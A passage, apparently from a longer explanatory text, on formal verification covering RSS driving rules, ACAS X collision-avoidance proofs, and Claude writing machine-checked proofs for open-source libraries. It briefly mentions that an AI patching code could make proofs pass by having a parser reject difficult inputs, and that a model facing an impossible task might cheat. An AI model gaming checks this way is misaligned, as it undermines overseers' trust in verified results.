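The description is also digital, so it contains ones and zeros that change with each tick, but no voltages, heat or radio waves. LeaVe's attacker sees when instructions retire, whereas someone with a probe on the power supply also sees how much current each one draws. Researchers have written "power contracts" for Ibex that cover some of this power leakage, and verified the design against them. But the actual current depends on the finished chip, including the length and spacing of its wires.

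A proof also cannot establish that the factory built the design it received without adding anything, such as the hidden capacitor that Tegmark and Omohundro worried about. Someone would have to inspect the chip itself. The analyst who studied the Pentium did this for one table, by stripping off the chip's metal layers and reading the table's 112 rows of transistors. A current processor has billions of transistors, too small to see with an ordinary microscope, and a chip no longer works once its metal layers are removed.

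## Automated cars and aircraft collision avoidance

A contract for a moving vehicle has to state assumptions about other people and the physical world, because the vehicle's designer cannot control them the way a chip designer controls what every wire does. For a car, someone has to choose what to assume about how hard the driver in front will brake, how wet the road is and whether a child will run out from behind a van.

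*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed the best-known contract for automated cars, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and wanted an alternative to demonstrating safety by mileage. Human drivers in the United States cause about one fatal accident per million hours, and they expected the public to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. Demonstrating that rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software.

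RSS starts from the duty of care in accident law, which requires people to take reasonable care when they do something that could harm others. Nobody could drive while guarding against everything others might do, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about the worst they will meet. RSS turns these assumptions into numbers. Its five rules cover following distance, cutting in, right of way, poor visibility and evasive action. The following-distance rule is the simplest, and it shows how the others work.

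### The safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car needs a gap of at least

d = max(0, vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B))

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking, and a is the most it may accelerate in the meantime. After that it brakes by at least b, while the front car brakes by at most B. The formula comes from comparing the places where the two cars stop:

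1. In the worst case, the rear car is accelerating when the front car brakes. During the response time it covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches the speed v + aρ.
2. A car that brakes steadily from speed u by b takes u/b seconds to stop, at an average speed of u/2, so it covers u²/(2b). For the rear car this is (v + aρ)²/(2b).
3. In the same way, the front car covers w²/(2B) before it stops.
4. The gap must make up the difference between the two distances. If the front car needs more road than the rear car, the difference is negative, and the max replaces it with 0.

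Comparing the stopping places is enough only if the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. In that case, after the two speeds become equal, the front car is always slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at 3 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21.5 metres before it brakes and 66.1 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres, so the gap must be 62.6 metres. If the designers assume the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 44.1 metres and the gap to 40.6 metres. The last column of the table shows how many cars per hour a lane can carry at these gaps if each car is 5 metres long.

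| Assumed braking of the rear car | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 40.6 m | 1,580 |
| 4 m/s² | 62.6 m | 1,065 |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 261 m | 270 |

The formula follows from school physics, but choosing which row's braking rate to assume is a judgement about how much risk to accept in exchange for more traffic. A lane can carry almost 50% more cars if the manufacturer assumes 6 m/s² rather than 4 m/s². But if rain reduces the real braking to 4 m/s², a car that keeps a gap of 40.6 metres can hit the one in front at about 48 km/h.

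The front car's braking involves the same judgement, and the rear car cannot measure it. Without an upper limit on B, the last term disappears and the gap grows to 87.6 metres, as if the front car were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set reasonable values, which could differ between human drivers and machines and between dry roads and snow.

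### Never to blame

RSS calls a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d, and prescribes a "proper response" to it. The rear car may accelerate by at most a during the response time. It must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and once it has stopped it must not start again while the danger lasts. The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions is an induction:

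1. The car sets off in a situation that is not dangerous.
2. Before any collision, there must be a moment at which the gap falls below d.
3. From that moment the car responds properly. Since d allows for the hardest braking the front car may do, the rear car either regains a safe gap or stops without touching the other.
4. The car drives on only when the gap is safe, and the argument continues from step 2.

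Like the loop invariant in the division program, the argument holds however many times the steps repeat, so it covers the whole journey. The car therefore never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then extend the definitions to lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and hidden objects, and prove that no collisions happen if everybody follows the rules. If somebody doesn't, whoever failed to respond properly is responsible under RSS.

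A car that follows the RSS rules is therefore never to blame for a crash, but it can still crash. On a motorway with vehicles on every side, it cannot avoid a neighbouring car that swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues remark that the only way to exclude this danger is to stay in the parking lot. Similarly, if a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may pass at normal speed, and RSS does not hold it responsible if she steps out when it is too close to stop.

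Some crashes have no clear culprit. Suppose a car is following another at 30 m/s when the front car swerves around a stationary vehicle. Even with very strong brakes, the follower would need a gap of about 45 metres to avoid hitting any obstacle the front car might hide. RSS does not require this gap, because motorway drivers commonly keep much smaller ones. If the follower hits the stationary vehicle, it has therefore broken no rule. The front car broke a rule by coming too close to the stationary vehicle, but it was not involved in the collision.

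Calling the guarantee "safety" is reasonable if we judge an automated car the way we judge a careful driver. But the proof does not account for how often other people break the rules, so predicting how many people will die on a road full of such cars requires different evidence.

### A guard around the driving software

The software that drives an automated car usually relies on neural networks, for which nobody has such a proof. RSS can still be useful, because it can restrict a driver without explaining how the driver makes its choices. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an RSS rule as a condition and a response, with a proof that the response causes no collision if it starts while the condition holds. In Hoare's notation:

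{gap > d} proper response {no collision}

A monitor compares the gap with d while the AI drives. If the gap becomes too small, the monitor hands control to a simple backup program that carries out the proper response. The monitor returns control to the AI once the gap is comfortably safe. The proof has to cover only the monitor and the backup program.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the 2017 paper expresses the motion of cars in equations but not the rules in a logic, so nobody can derive the rules' consequences systematically. It rewrites the rules in a logic of obligation and permission, and notes that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof of the rule for following another car, done in KeYmaera X, a proof tool for systems that move. The project also turned the proved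 model into Python code and ran it in a simulator, with monitors measuring how closely the simulated cars matched the model.

Such tests can reveal a mismatch between the model and the simulator, but they provide little evidence about real roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had argued that simulators are hard to trust. A simulator may correctly predict one driving program's accident rate without modelling how people react to an odd manoeuvre that only another program makes.

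### Better brakes and icy hills

A more damaging criticism came from a joint project of Intel and the safety company Edge Case Research. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) found that the formula can give too small a gap when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars are again travelling at 20 m/s, with the same response time and acceleration as before, but the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s². The formula gives a gap of 4.6 metres because it compares only where the two cars would stop. After 1 second, the rear car is doing 23 m/s and the front car 16 m/s, and the gap has shrunk by 3.5 metres. The rear car needs another 1.75 seconds to slow to the front car's speed, and the gap shrinks by a further 6.1 metres in that time. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 9.6 metres, and with only 4.6 it hits the front car while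 both are still moving.

The original proof is correct because it assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. But the 2017 paper also suggests a higher value of b for automated cars because they brake better than people do, and an engineer who follows this suggestion may violate this assumption without noticing. Koopman and colleagues give a second formula for this case.

Their other objections concern the values that go into the formula. Braking depends on the tyres, the road surface and the slope, and a car in a tight bend has less grip for braking because it uses some to turn. Brakes fade when they overheat and lose force when they are wet. The front car may have new tyres or improved brakes that raise its B, and its braking also depends on the strength of its driver's leg. Sensors add random errors, and any series of readings may, with some small probability, be badly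 wrong.

One could choose values that cover the worst of all these conditions, and the last row of the table above shows the result. Koopman and colleagues doubt that anyone would want a car that always keeps the distance appropriate to an icy hill. They propose dividing the conditions into small regions, such as "flat, dry road" and "icy slope", each with its own limits and its own proof. This is an improvement because the car no longer has to keep the gap for ice on a dry road, but the uncertainty about braking becomes uncertainty about which region the car is in. If the car mistakes black ice for wet tarmac, it will use the limits for wet tarmac, and the proof for those limits doesn't cover ice.

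### A standard for the assumptions

In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for the assumptions in such models. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users that developers of an automated car must take into account. In assume-guarantee terms, it standardises part of what a car may assume. The responsible IEEE committee's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, states that the standard does not guarantee that a car is safe and that errors in perception and prediction are outside its scope.

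A companion guide, IEEE 3321, followed in 2024. It describes how to choose which assumptions apply to a scene, update them as the scene changes, and find suitable values or ranges for them. The committee has also completed an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, which IEEE says adds scenarios and road users.

The standard makes disagreements easier to locate, because manufacturers that use different formulas must still each say how hard they assume the car in front might brake. But a car that takes every listed assumption into account can still fail to detect a pedestrian.

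### An argument about the word "have"

In 2024, users of the forum LessWrong debated how much one can claim for such proofs. The post *proveably safe self driving cars* offered cars as an example of provable safety in the physical world. It proposed building a car in layers, with a verified operating-system kernel at the bottom, then sensors with known failure rates, then RSS as a guard around the neural network that drives. According to the post, if all cars followed the rules, they would only have accidents when their sensors were wrong.

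A commenter named Oliver called this an obvious falsehood. He argued that the road might be more slippery than the car estimates, the car might misread the road layout, or an obstacle might force it off the marked lanes, and that pedestrians do not follow RSS. In his view, the RSS proof applies to a very simplified world, and the whole difficulty is extending it to real roads. The author replied that he had meant accidents the car causes. He changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, illegal acts, meteors and lightning.

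Oliver was right about the original sentence, and the correction doesn't answer one of his objections. A car that overestimates its grip on ice can cause a crash even if it detects the other cars perfectly. The author left slippery roads to ordinary engineering analysis, which estimates failure rates, so the result for the whole car is a probability rather than a proof. Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argued that safety in an open world cannot be proved because nobody can fully measure the gaps in a system's knowledge. He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far people can reduce the assumptions. The author added the phrase to his title.

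Another commenter doubted that blame can be defined so neatly. A skid on oil may be the fault of a saboteur or of the driver of a lorry that tipped over, and a skid on ice may be the fault of a city that didn't salt the road. A further objection was that the guard around the neural network would either restrict the car so much that it could hardly drive, or permit actions that nobody could prove safe. The author thought this too pessimistic, since most of the rules require little more than a limit on speed. He has a point about the rule on following distance, because the monitor only has to compare two distances. He conceded that evasive action is much harder to guard.

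Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for provable contracts, supported the post but raised a different problem by listing ten ways malicious people or AIs could profit from controlling cars. Some involve crashes, such as murder for hire, extortion and insurance fraud, and a car that obeyed RSS would not cause them. But a hijacked van can keep a safe distance from every other vehicle while carrying explosives or stealing parcels, and several stopped cars can block a road without breaking the following-distance rule. Omohundro wants manufacturers to supply machine-checkable certificates that also cover threats like these.

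The author suggested that hardware checks could immobilise a car whose software someone has altered, but that other systems should detect terrorism. He did not want a car that refuses to start because its passenger has stolen something. This is a sensible limit for a traffic contract, but it means that "provably safe" does not cover theft or hijacking unless a separate contract does.

### Advice for pilots

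Large passenger aircraft carry a system, TCAS, that tells the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace it. The main requirement is easier to state than the rules of the road: the system must prevent near mid-air collisions, in which another aircraft comes within 500 feet (about 150 metres) horizontally and 100 feet (about 30 metres) vertically at the same time.

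ACAS X chooses its advice from an enormous table of scores. A computer calculated the scores from the probabilities that aircraft will climb, descend or turn, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. In flight, the system looks up the entries closest to the current situation, blends them, and picks the option with the best score. It can give 16 kinds of advice to avoid a single aircraft, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", or declare the aircraft clear of conflict.

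No proof could show that the advice always works, because two aircraft may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore worked with the system's developers to identify the positions and speeds from which each kind of advice is certain to prevent a near collision. They then compared the system's table of advice with these results.

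The calculation needs a hybrid model, which Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes as a combination of discrete and continuous dynamics. The advice changes in steps, while the aircraft move continuously. Differential equations describe the flight by stating how fast each quantity changes:

r′ = −c,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a

Here the horizontal distance r to the other aircraft shrinks at a constant closing speed c. The other aircraft's height above one's own is h, and one's own vertical speed relative to it is v. The pilot controls the vertical acceleration a. The mark ′ stands for change per second, so h′ = −v means that climbing at 10 feet per second reduces h by 10 feet every second.

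The contract puts these equations inside a program. In simplified form, it reads:

safe → [(keep the advice or choose new safe advice; choose a; fly)*] (|r| > 500 or |h| > 100)

The star means that the steps in round brackets may repeat any number of times. The square brackets mean that the condition after them holds at the end of every possible run. Because a flight may end at any moment, the condition must hold throughout the flight. The formula is a Hoare triple in another notation, with "safe" as its precondition. The proof covers infinitely many flight paths, and the pilot may choose any acceleration that complies with the advice. If the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the aircraft is climbing more slowly, the pilot must accelerate upwards at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity.

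### Deriving the safe region

To find out what "safe" has to mean, one follows the pilot who complies as weakly as the advice allows. Suppose an aircraft is flying level, another is approaching head-on at the same height, and the closing speed is 500 feet per second. ACAS X advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second:

1. A quarter of gravity is about 8 feet per second squared, so the aircraft reaches 25 feet per second after about 3 seconds, by which time it has gained 39 feet.
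2. From then on, its height after t seconds is 25t − 39 feet, which exceeds 100 feet after 5.6 seconds.
3. In that time, the other aircraft comes 2,800 feet closer. It must still be 500 feet away, so the advice is safe from a distance of about 3,300 feet.

A pilot who climbs harder is higher at every moment and therefore also safe. This assumes that the pilot reacts immediately. The fuller model allows the pilot to take 3 seconds to comply and, during that time, to accelerate downward at up to a third of the acceleration of gravity. The aircraft may then lose height and have to stop descending before it can climb, so the advice is safe only from a distance of about 9,000 feet. As with the rear car's brakes, an assumption about one person's behaviour changes the distance nearly threefold.

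Jeannin and colleagues described the region with two formulas. The first states that the aircraft will be far enough apart at every future time t, which suits a proof. The second gives the region's boundary directly as straight lines and parabolas, so a computer can test a position with simple arithmetic. They proved that the two formulas are equivalent in KeYmaera, the forerunner of KeYmaera X. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses this pair as a test case for a general method of rewriting a hybrid model without repeating its safety proof. The proof for the first formula carries over to the second with little extra work. This is useful because engineers revise such models constantly.

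### Billions of disagreements

The table that Jeannin and colleagues examined, from the thirteenth development version of ACAS X, covers 648,591,384,375 combinations of positions, speeds and previous advice. They counted a combination as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the safety condition although some other advice would pass. They found 15,160,434,734 counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent, for a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react, and 2.4 per cent for one who reacts immediately. The remaining combinations were not all safe, since they include situations that no advice could provably resolve.

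In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) give a similar number of counterexamples, about 15 billion, but say they checked only the roughly 196 billion combinations in which the previous message was "clear of conflict". Nearly 8 per cent of those were counterexamples. The percentage therefore depends a good deal on which situations are counted, and neither figure is the chance of a collision in flight, because the table counts rare and common situations equally.

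In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute while another, 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, descends at 1,500 feet per minute. They will pass each other in 20 seconds. If both carry on, the first will climb 660 feet and the second will descend 500, leaving them 560 feet apart vertically. But the table advises the first pilot not to climb. The aircraft then levels off after gaining only 68 feet, and the other passes 32 feet above it. The advice therefore causes a near collision unless ACAS X corrects it in time. The ACAS X developers had independently found this behaviour in simulations and were already correcting it. The proof-based comparison, however, checked every entry in the table and could also identify advice that would have worked.

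Many of the 15 billion counterexamples were false alarms. The first contract required each piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. But ACAS X can change its advice every second, and it begins with mild advice to avoid disturbing pilots unnecessarily. The researchers ran many of the counterexamples through the full system, and its later advice resolved many of them. The contract was stricter than the designers had intended, so a violation often revealed a flaw in the specification rather than in the aircraft system.

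Jeannin and colleagues therefore wrote a second contract, which accepts advice as "safeable" if a later, stronger instruction can still prevent a near collision. The number of counterexamples fell to between 32 and 899 million, or at most 0.14 per cent of the table, depending on how quickly the pilot reacts and how sharply the aircraft may accelerate. These cases deserve more attention because ACAS X may no longer be able to correct its mistake.

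In one case, two aircraft are descending, the upper one 300 feet above the other and 1,500 feet away. The upper aircraft descends at 3,000 feet per minute and the lower one at 2,000. The table's advisory for the lower pilot is to maintain the descent. But the strongest descent advisory in ACAS X is 2,500 feet per minute, so the upper aircraft keeps gaining on the lower one. Telling the lower pilot to climb at once would have avoided the conflict. The researchers passed such cases to the developers as test scenarios.

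The comparison took about 8 days on 480 processor cores, but it did not verify ACAS X. It examined only the points stored in the table, and a real aircraft is almost always between them. When ACAS X blends the scores of neighbouring points, an option that is best at none of them can score best in the middle. The comparison also left out adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, such as those near the ground. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call it a thorough test of the table. Only the safe regions have a proof. They discussed with the developers whether ACAS X could check its advice against these regions in flight and replace it where necessary. The proved formula would then serve as a check on the table's advice, as RSS can for a neural network's output.

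### What each contract assumes

| | Following a car under RSS | The first proofs about ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| The other party | Brakes by at most B and does not reverse | Flies straight at constant speed and does not react |
| One's own driver or pilot | Responds within ρ, then brakes by at least b | Complies within a few seconds, with a minimum acceleration |
| Sensors | Report the gap and both speeds correctly | Report the position and speed of both aircraft perfectly |
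| Equipment | Brakes, tyres and road allow braking by b | The aircraft can climb or descend as advised |
| Guarantee | The car never causes a rear-end collision | No near collision occurs |

The two contracts make different kinds of assumptions about the other party. RSS assumes a limit on how hard the front car brakes, and this limit is partly a rule, so a driver who brakes harder takes over the responsibility. The aircraft contract assumes that the other aircraft flies straight, which is only a prediction. Jeannin and colleagues justify it by noting that most planes fly straight most of the time, but a pilot who turns has done nothing wrong. The aircraft contract also guarantees more, because it counts a near collision as a failure whoever caused it. It can do this because the sky is emptier than a road and has no pedestrians, and because the contract covers only encounters that begin in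 a safe region.

The prediction is weakest when both aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, since each will then react to the other. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) relaxes it by treating the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions. Its proofs establish conditions under which one's own aircraft always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision, even if the other aircraft changes course. Preventing the collision still depends on someone choosing and flying that manoeuvre.

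Both contracts treat sensors as perfect, although the 2017 proposal for cars deals with sensor errors separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if at least two independent systems can detect every object, testing them on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving is enough to reach the target of one fatality per billion hours. This figure depends on the systems failing independently. Two systems that each miss an object once in 100,000 cases will both miss it once in 10 billion, unless conditions such as fog or low sun make them fail together.

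The behaviour of the aircraft's own pilot is the hardest to guarantee through engineering, because ACAS X only gives advice. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions. A proof that assumes the pilot follows the system's advice does not cover a pilot who obeys the controller instead.

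## Proofs written by Claude for 123 open-source libraries

Specialists wrote the contracts for kernels, chips and aircraft by hand, and some spent years on the proofs. Most software never gets that much attention. The libraries that unpack files and decode images inside browsers and phones may have only a few volunteers maintaining them. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a program verification company, published a study in which the AI model Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a defence against AI hackers. Since AI can now find and exploit bugs easily, the usual defences no longer suffice, and programmers need ways to prove that code has no bugs.

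### From a test to a specification

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. For each test, programmers write a harness, a short piece of code that takes any string of bytes and passes it to one entry point of the library. A program called the fuzzer generates millions of these strings, mostly by altering earlier ones, and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. If the library crashes, the fuzzer saves the string that caused it.

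The harness for a library that reads XML files might do just three things: create a parser, give it the bytes x, and delete the parser. It doesn't have to know what the right result is, because a crash is always wrong. This also makes it easy to turn into a contract. The fuzzer tries some values of x, and the contract covers all of them:

size(x) < 64 MB → □ (harness(x) has not crashed)

that is, whatever bytes somebody supplies, as long as there are less than 64 megabytes of them, the harness never crashes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer will ever get through them. Claude translated the existing harnesses into formal specifications of this kind. Nobody had to write a contract from scratch, because the programmers who wrote the tests had already chosen the entry points and the order of the calls.

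The contract must also define a crash. A program that reads one byte past the end of an array often keeps running with whatever byte is there, and hackers like such faults because they cause no visible failure. Fuzz testers usually build extra checks into the program that stop it at the first stray access. A contract with a looser definition of a crash than these checks use would accept programs that the tests reject. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes the theorems as proofs that there are no memory errors, and the faults that Claude found include stray reads and writes.

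### A proof about machine code

The theorems are about compiled programs, not about the C code that people write. The procedure has five steps:

1. A compiler turns the library and its harness into a program for RISC-V, the open instruction set that Ibex also uses.
2. A formal model describes what each instruction does to the registers and memory, and how Linux responds when the program asks it for something, such as the contents of a file.
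3. The contract becomes a theorem about this model.
4. Claude writes a proof, and the proof assistant Rocq accepts or rejects it.
5. If the proof fails because the library has a fault, Claude tracks the fault down, patches the code and writes a new proof for the patched version.

Because the proofs are about machine code, nobody has to rewrite a library in a language designed for verification, which OpenNET considers the main advantage of the approach. The compiler does not have to be trusted either, because the theorem describes the compiled program, including any mistakes the compiler introduced. The seL4 team needed separate tools to avoid trusting the compiler.

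Each theorem covers only one RISC-V program, which hardly anyone uses. Most people run these libraries on Intel, AMD or Arm processors, for which the compiler produces different instructions that the proof does not cover. They still benefit from repairs to the C code, because a fault there affects every version.

Claude proved the contract for 239 entry points in about 180 million lines of Rocq. According to OpenNET, a typical program has 18,000 instructions and a proof of about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. The proof for one parser with 391 lines of C took about 630,000 lines, or about 1,600 per line of C, compared with 27 for seL4. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* gives about 60,000 lines for the Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, a famous result about maps. Length is a poor measure of difficulty here, because a single line of C can become a dozen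 instructions, and each needs a proof that the address it uses is valid.

### Faults that years of testing had missed

Claude found hundreds of faults that fuzzing had not. РБК-Україна's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* lists five, including a counter in decompression code that could drop below zero and cause a write outside the permitted memory. A simplified example shows how a proof exposes such a fault.

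Suppose a program unpacks a file into 100 bytes of memory. It keeps a position, which starts at 0, and a counter called left, which starts at 100, and it continues writing until the counter is exactly 0. The proof needs the invariant

position + left = 100

Writing a byte adds 1 to the position and takes 1 from the counter, so the invariant still holds. But the file may also contain a command to skip 5 bytes, which the program carries out without checking the counter. To show that the invariant holds after a skip, Claude would have to prove that left ≥ 5, and nothing in the program implies this. If only 3 bytes are left, subtracting 5 gives −2, which wraps round to 4,294,967,294 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the program goes on writing far past the end of its memory. Checking the missing condition, left ≥ 5, before each skip would fix this.

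Another fault, in an image decoder, appears only with an input of nearly 64 MB and more than 2 GB of working memory. Fuzzers tend to use short inputs because they can try more of them in the same time, whereas a proof treats the size as a symbol and so covers every size the contract allows. If the researchers had set the contract's limit at 32 MB, the decoder would have passed with the fault in place.

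The fault in libexpat, a popular XML parser, was a buffer overflow, in which certain inputs made the program write past the end of its memory. It is now listed in the public vulnerability database as CVE-2026-56132. A fourth fault caused a stray read that depended on the order of operations on open files. The last let someone bypass a restriction on loading files, although the crash contract does not forbid such a bypass.

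In a trial with seven planted faults, random testing missed five. That is plausible, since a fault that requires specific values in four specific bytes appears in only one random string in 4.3 billion. Fuzzers improve on these odds by building on inputs that reached new code, but this doesn't help if the dangerous input takes the same path through the program as a harmless one. Seven planted faults are too few to estimate what share of natural faults fuzzing misses.

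### What the crash contract leaves out

The study covers only single-threaded, statically linked programs. A single-threaded program does one thing at a time, so the proofs do not cover the kind of fault that let two cash machines pay out from the same balance. A statically linked program contains its own copy of all the library code it uses, whereas most programs on a laptop load shared libraries when they start.

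The proofs also rely on a model of the Linux process, and an error in that model can hide a fault in a library. For example, if the model granted every request for memory, a library that crashes when the system refuses a request would pass. According to OpenNET, the proofs also do not cover hardware that malfunctions.

The theorem also covers only the sequences of calls that the harness makes. If the harness creates a parser, uses it once and deletes it, the theorem doesn't cover a browser that deletes the parser and then tries to use it again. Because the specification is derived from tests, it leaves out any case the testers overlooked.

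An XML parser that ignores its input and returns immediately satisfies the contract. This matters in practice because Claude may change the code when a proof fails, and rejecting every difficult file would make many proofs easier. The library's ordinary tests, or a person who reads the patch, have to catch such a change.

The study also includes two contracts that specify the right result. One is for the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method. Claude proved that the code conforms to RFC 1950, the format's published specification. RFC 1950 is in English, but much of it is precise enough to formalise with little room for dispute. For example, the first two bytes, read as one number, must be a multiple of 31. The common pair 120 and 156 gives 120 × 256 + 156 = 30,876, which is 31 × 996.

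Programming languages seldom have such a simple description. In the other case, the researchers used AI to generate an interpreter for part of Python, written in Rust, with a proof in Verus, a verification tool for Rust. The contract required it to behave like CPython, the standard interpreter. CPython is a large C program and not a formal definition, so someone had to state formally what it does. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random Python programs on both interpreters, and the results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases. The roughly 850 other programs involved known edge cases.

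These tests mainly check the specification, because the proof already establishes that the new interpreter matches this formal description of Python. If the interpreter's output differs from CPython's, the specification most likely differs from CPython's behavior too.

### The price of a proof

Smith (2026) writes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that formal verification used to be too expensive for almost everyone. The first proof of seL4 took 20 person-years for 200,000 lines. At that rate, Claude's 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years. That figure overstates the human work needed, because Claude's proofs are much wordier than a person's, but volunteers could not supply even a tenth of it.

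Keeping a proof up to date may matter even more than writing it. According to Inc. Russia, Apple verified a cryptographic library but has to update it cautiously because each audit takes so long. If an AI can repeat the proof after every change, programmers can add features without giving up the proof. РБК-Україна reports that Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of old proofs to lower the cost further.

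Inc. Russia reports that &Truth, a start-up that wants to verify programs in any language, has raised $70 million, and that Harmonic has raised $295 million. Metz writes that &Truth and its competitors want AI to do in hours or days what takes experts years.

When proofs are easy to produce, specifications become the scarce part. Theorem had already tried another way to get specifications without a person writing them. Its paper *lf-lean* describes a tool, rocq-dove, that reads a program written in Rocq and generates the theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. An AI then writes the translation and the proof. Theorem argues that the idea extends well beyond translation, because many new features in a large program rework old ones, and their specifications follow from those of the old features.

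This works well for a translation, since "behaves like the original" covers everything the program does. But any fault in the original becomes part of the contract, and the copy has to reproduce it. The approach also doesn't work when a program must do something new, because there is no original to specify the new behavior.

### Grading a specification

Someone who wants a new program usually has a description in ordinary language, which an AI would have to turn into a formal specification. Researchers long measured the other half of the work, writing code and a proof for a given specification. The vericoding benchmark of September 2025, a collection of 12,504 specifications, mainly tests that half. Models of the time solved 27 per cent of the tasks in Lean and 82 per cent in Dafny, a language in which automatic provers do more of the proving.

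Scores on small tasks of this type are now close to perfect. *MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one AI agent coordinates many others, each of which reports why a proof failed. It solved 76 of the 77 tasks in the benchmark AlgoVeri, against 65 for the best earlier system. Whole projects with many modules are harder. In *Vero*, a benchmark from August 2026, the strongest agent completely solved 27 of 43 projects and could not prove any specification in the hardest ones.

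In all three benchmarks, the specification comes with the task, but it can be wrong. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that some of the vericoding benchmark's specifications came from AI translations of programming problems and documentation. Some were incomplete or inconsistent, and some did not compile, so the benchmark's builders treated repairing them as part of their work.

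To grade a specification by itself, one needs examples of right and wrong results. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the list is 3, 8, 5. The right answer is 8, and two wrong ones are 5 and 1,000:

| Proposed specification | 8 | 5 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The result is at least as large as every number in the list | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| The result is in the list | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
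| Both of the above | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| The result is in the list and larger than every number in it | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

The first two specifications are too weak. For example, a program could satisfy the first by always returning an enormous number. Only the negative examples, 5 and 1,000, reveal this weakness. No program can satisfy the last specification, because the result would have to be larger than itself, and the positive example reveals this problem.

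A precondition can go wrong in the opposite way, by being too strict. If it requires a list with fewer than 0 numbers, no list qualifies, so every program satisfies the contract, including one that does nothing. Checking whether the precondition accepts a valid input is enough to catch this error.

*VeriContest* (2026) applies such tests to 1,006 problems from programming competitions, each with positive and negative examples. A Verus specification is hard to test because it is a logical statement, which may contain "for all", and a computer can't normally run it. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) solves this by compiling specifications into ordinary Rust code. An agent can then write a specification, run it on sample cases, see which ones it gets wrong and try again.

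Writing the specification, the code and the proof together is much harder than any one of these tasks. In VeriContest, every model scored below 7 per cent when it had to produce all three for the same problem. Those models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher. Proofs used to be harder than specifications. In the first results on Verina, a Lean benchmark from 2025, the best model wrote an adequate specification for about half of the tasks but a proof for fewer than 5 per cent. Provers have since improved so much that specifications look like the next obstacle.

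A proof can sometimes show that a specification is wrong, although examples cannot show that it is right in every case. Vero lets a stuck agent instead prove that no program could satisfy the specification, or that the reference solution violates it. These proofs exposed errors in the benchmark, which were then corrected. MAESTRO can likewise return a machine-checked proof that its target is false. Without this option, a model given an impossible task can only keep trying or look for a way to cheat.

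Proofs of this kind can reveal contradictions but not requirements missing from the specification. A specification that says too little is easy to satisfy, and only someone who knows what the program is for will notice what is missing. Unlike a competition problem, a company's payroll program doesn't come with a judge's test cases. When Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify the code of the messaging app Signal, human experts reviewed every specification, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026).

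### Finding a fault when nobody has stated the rule

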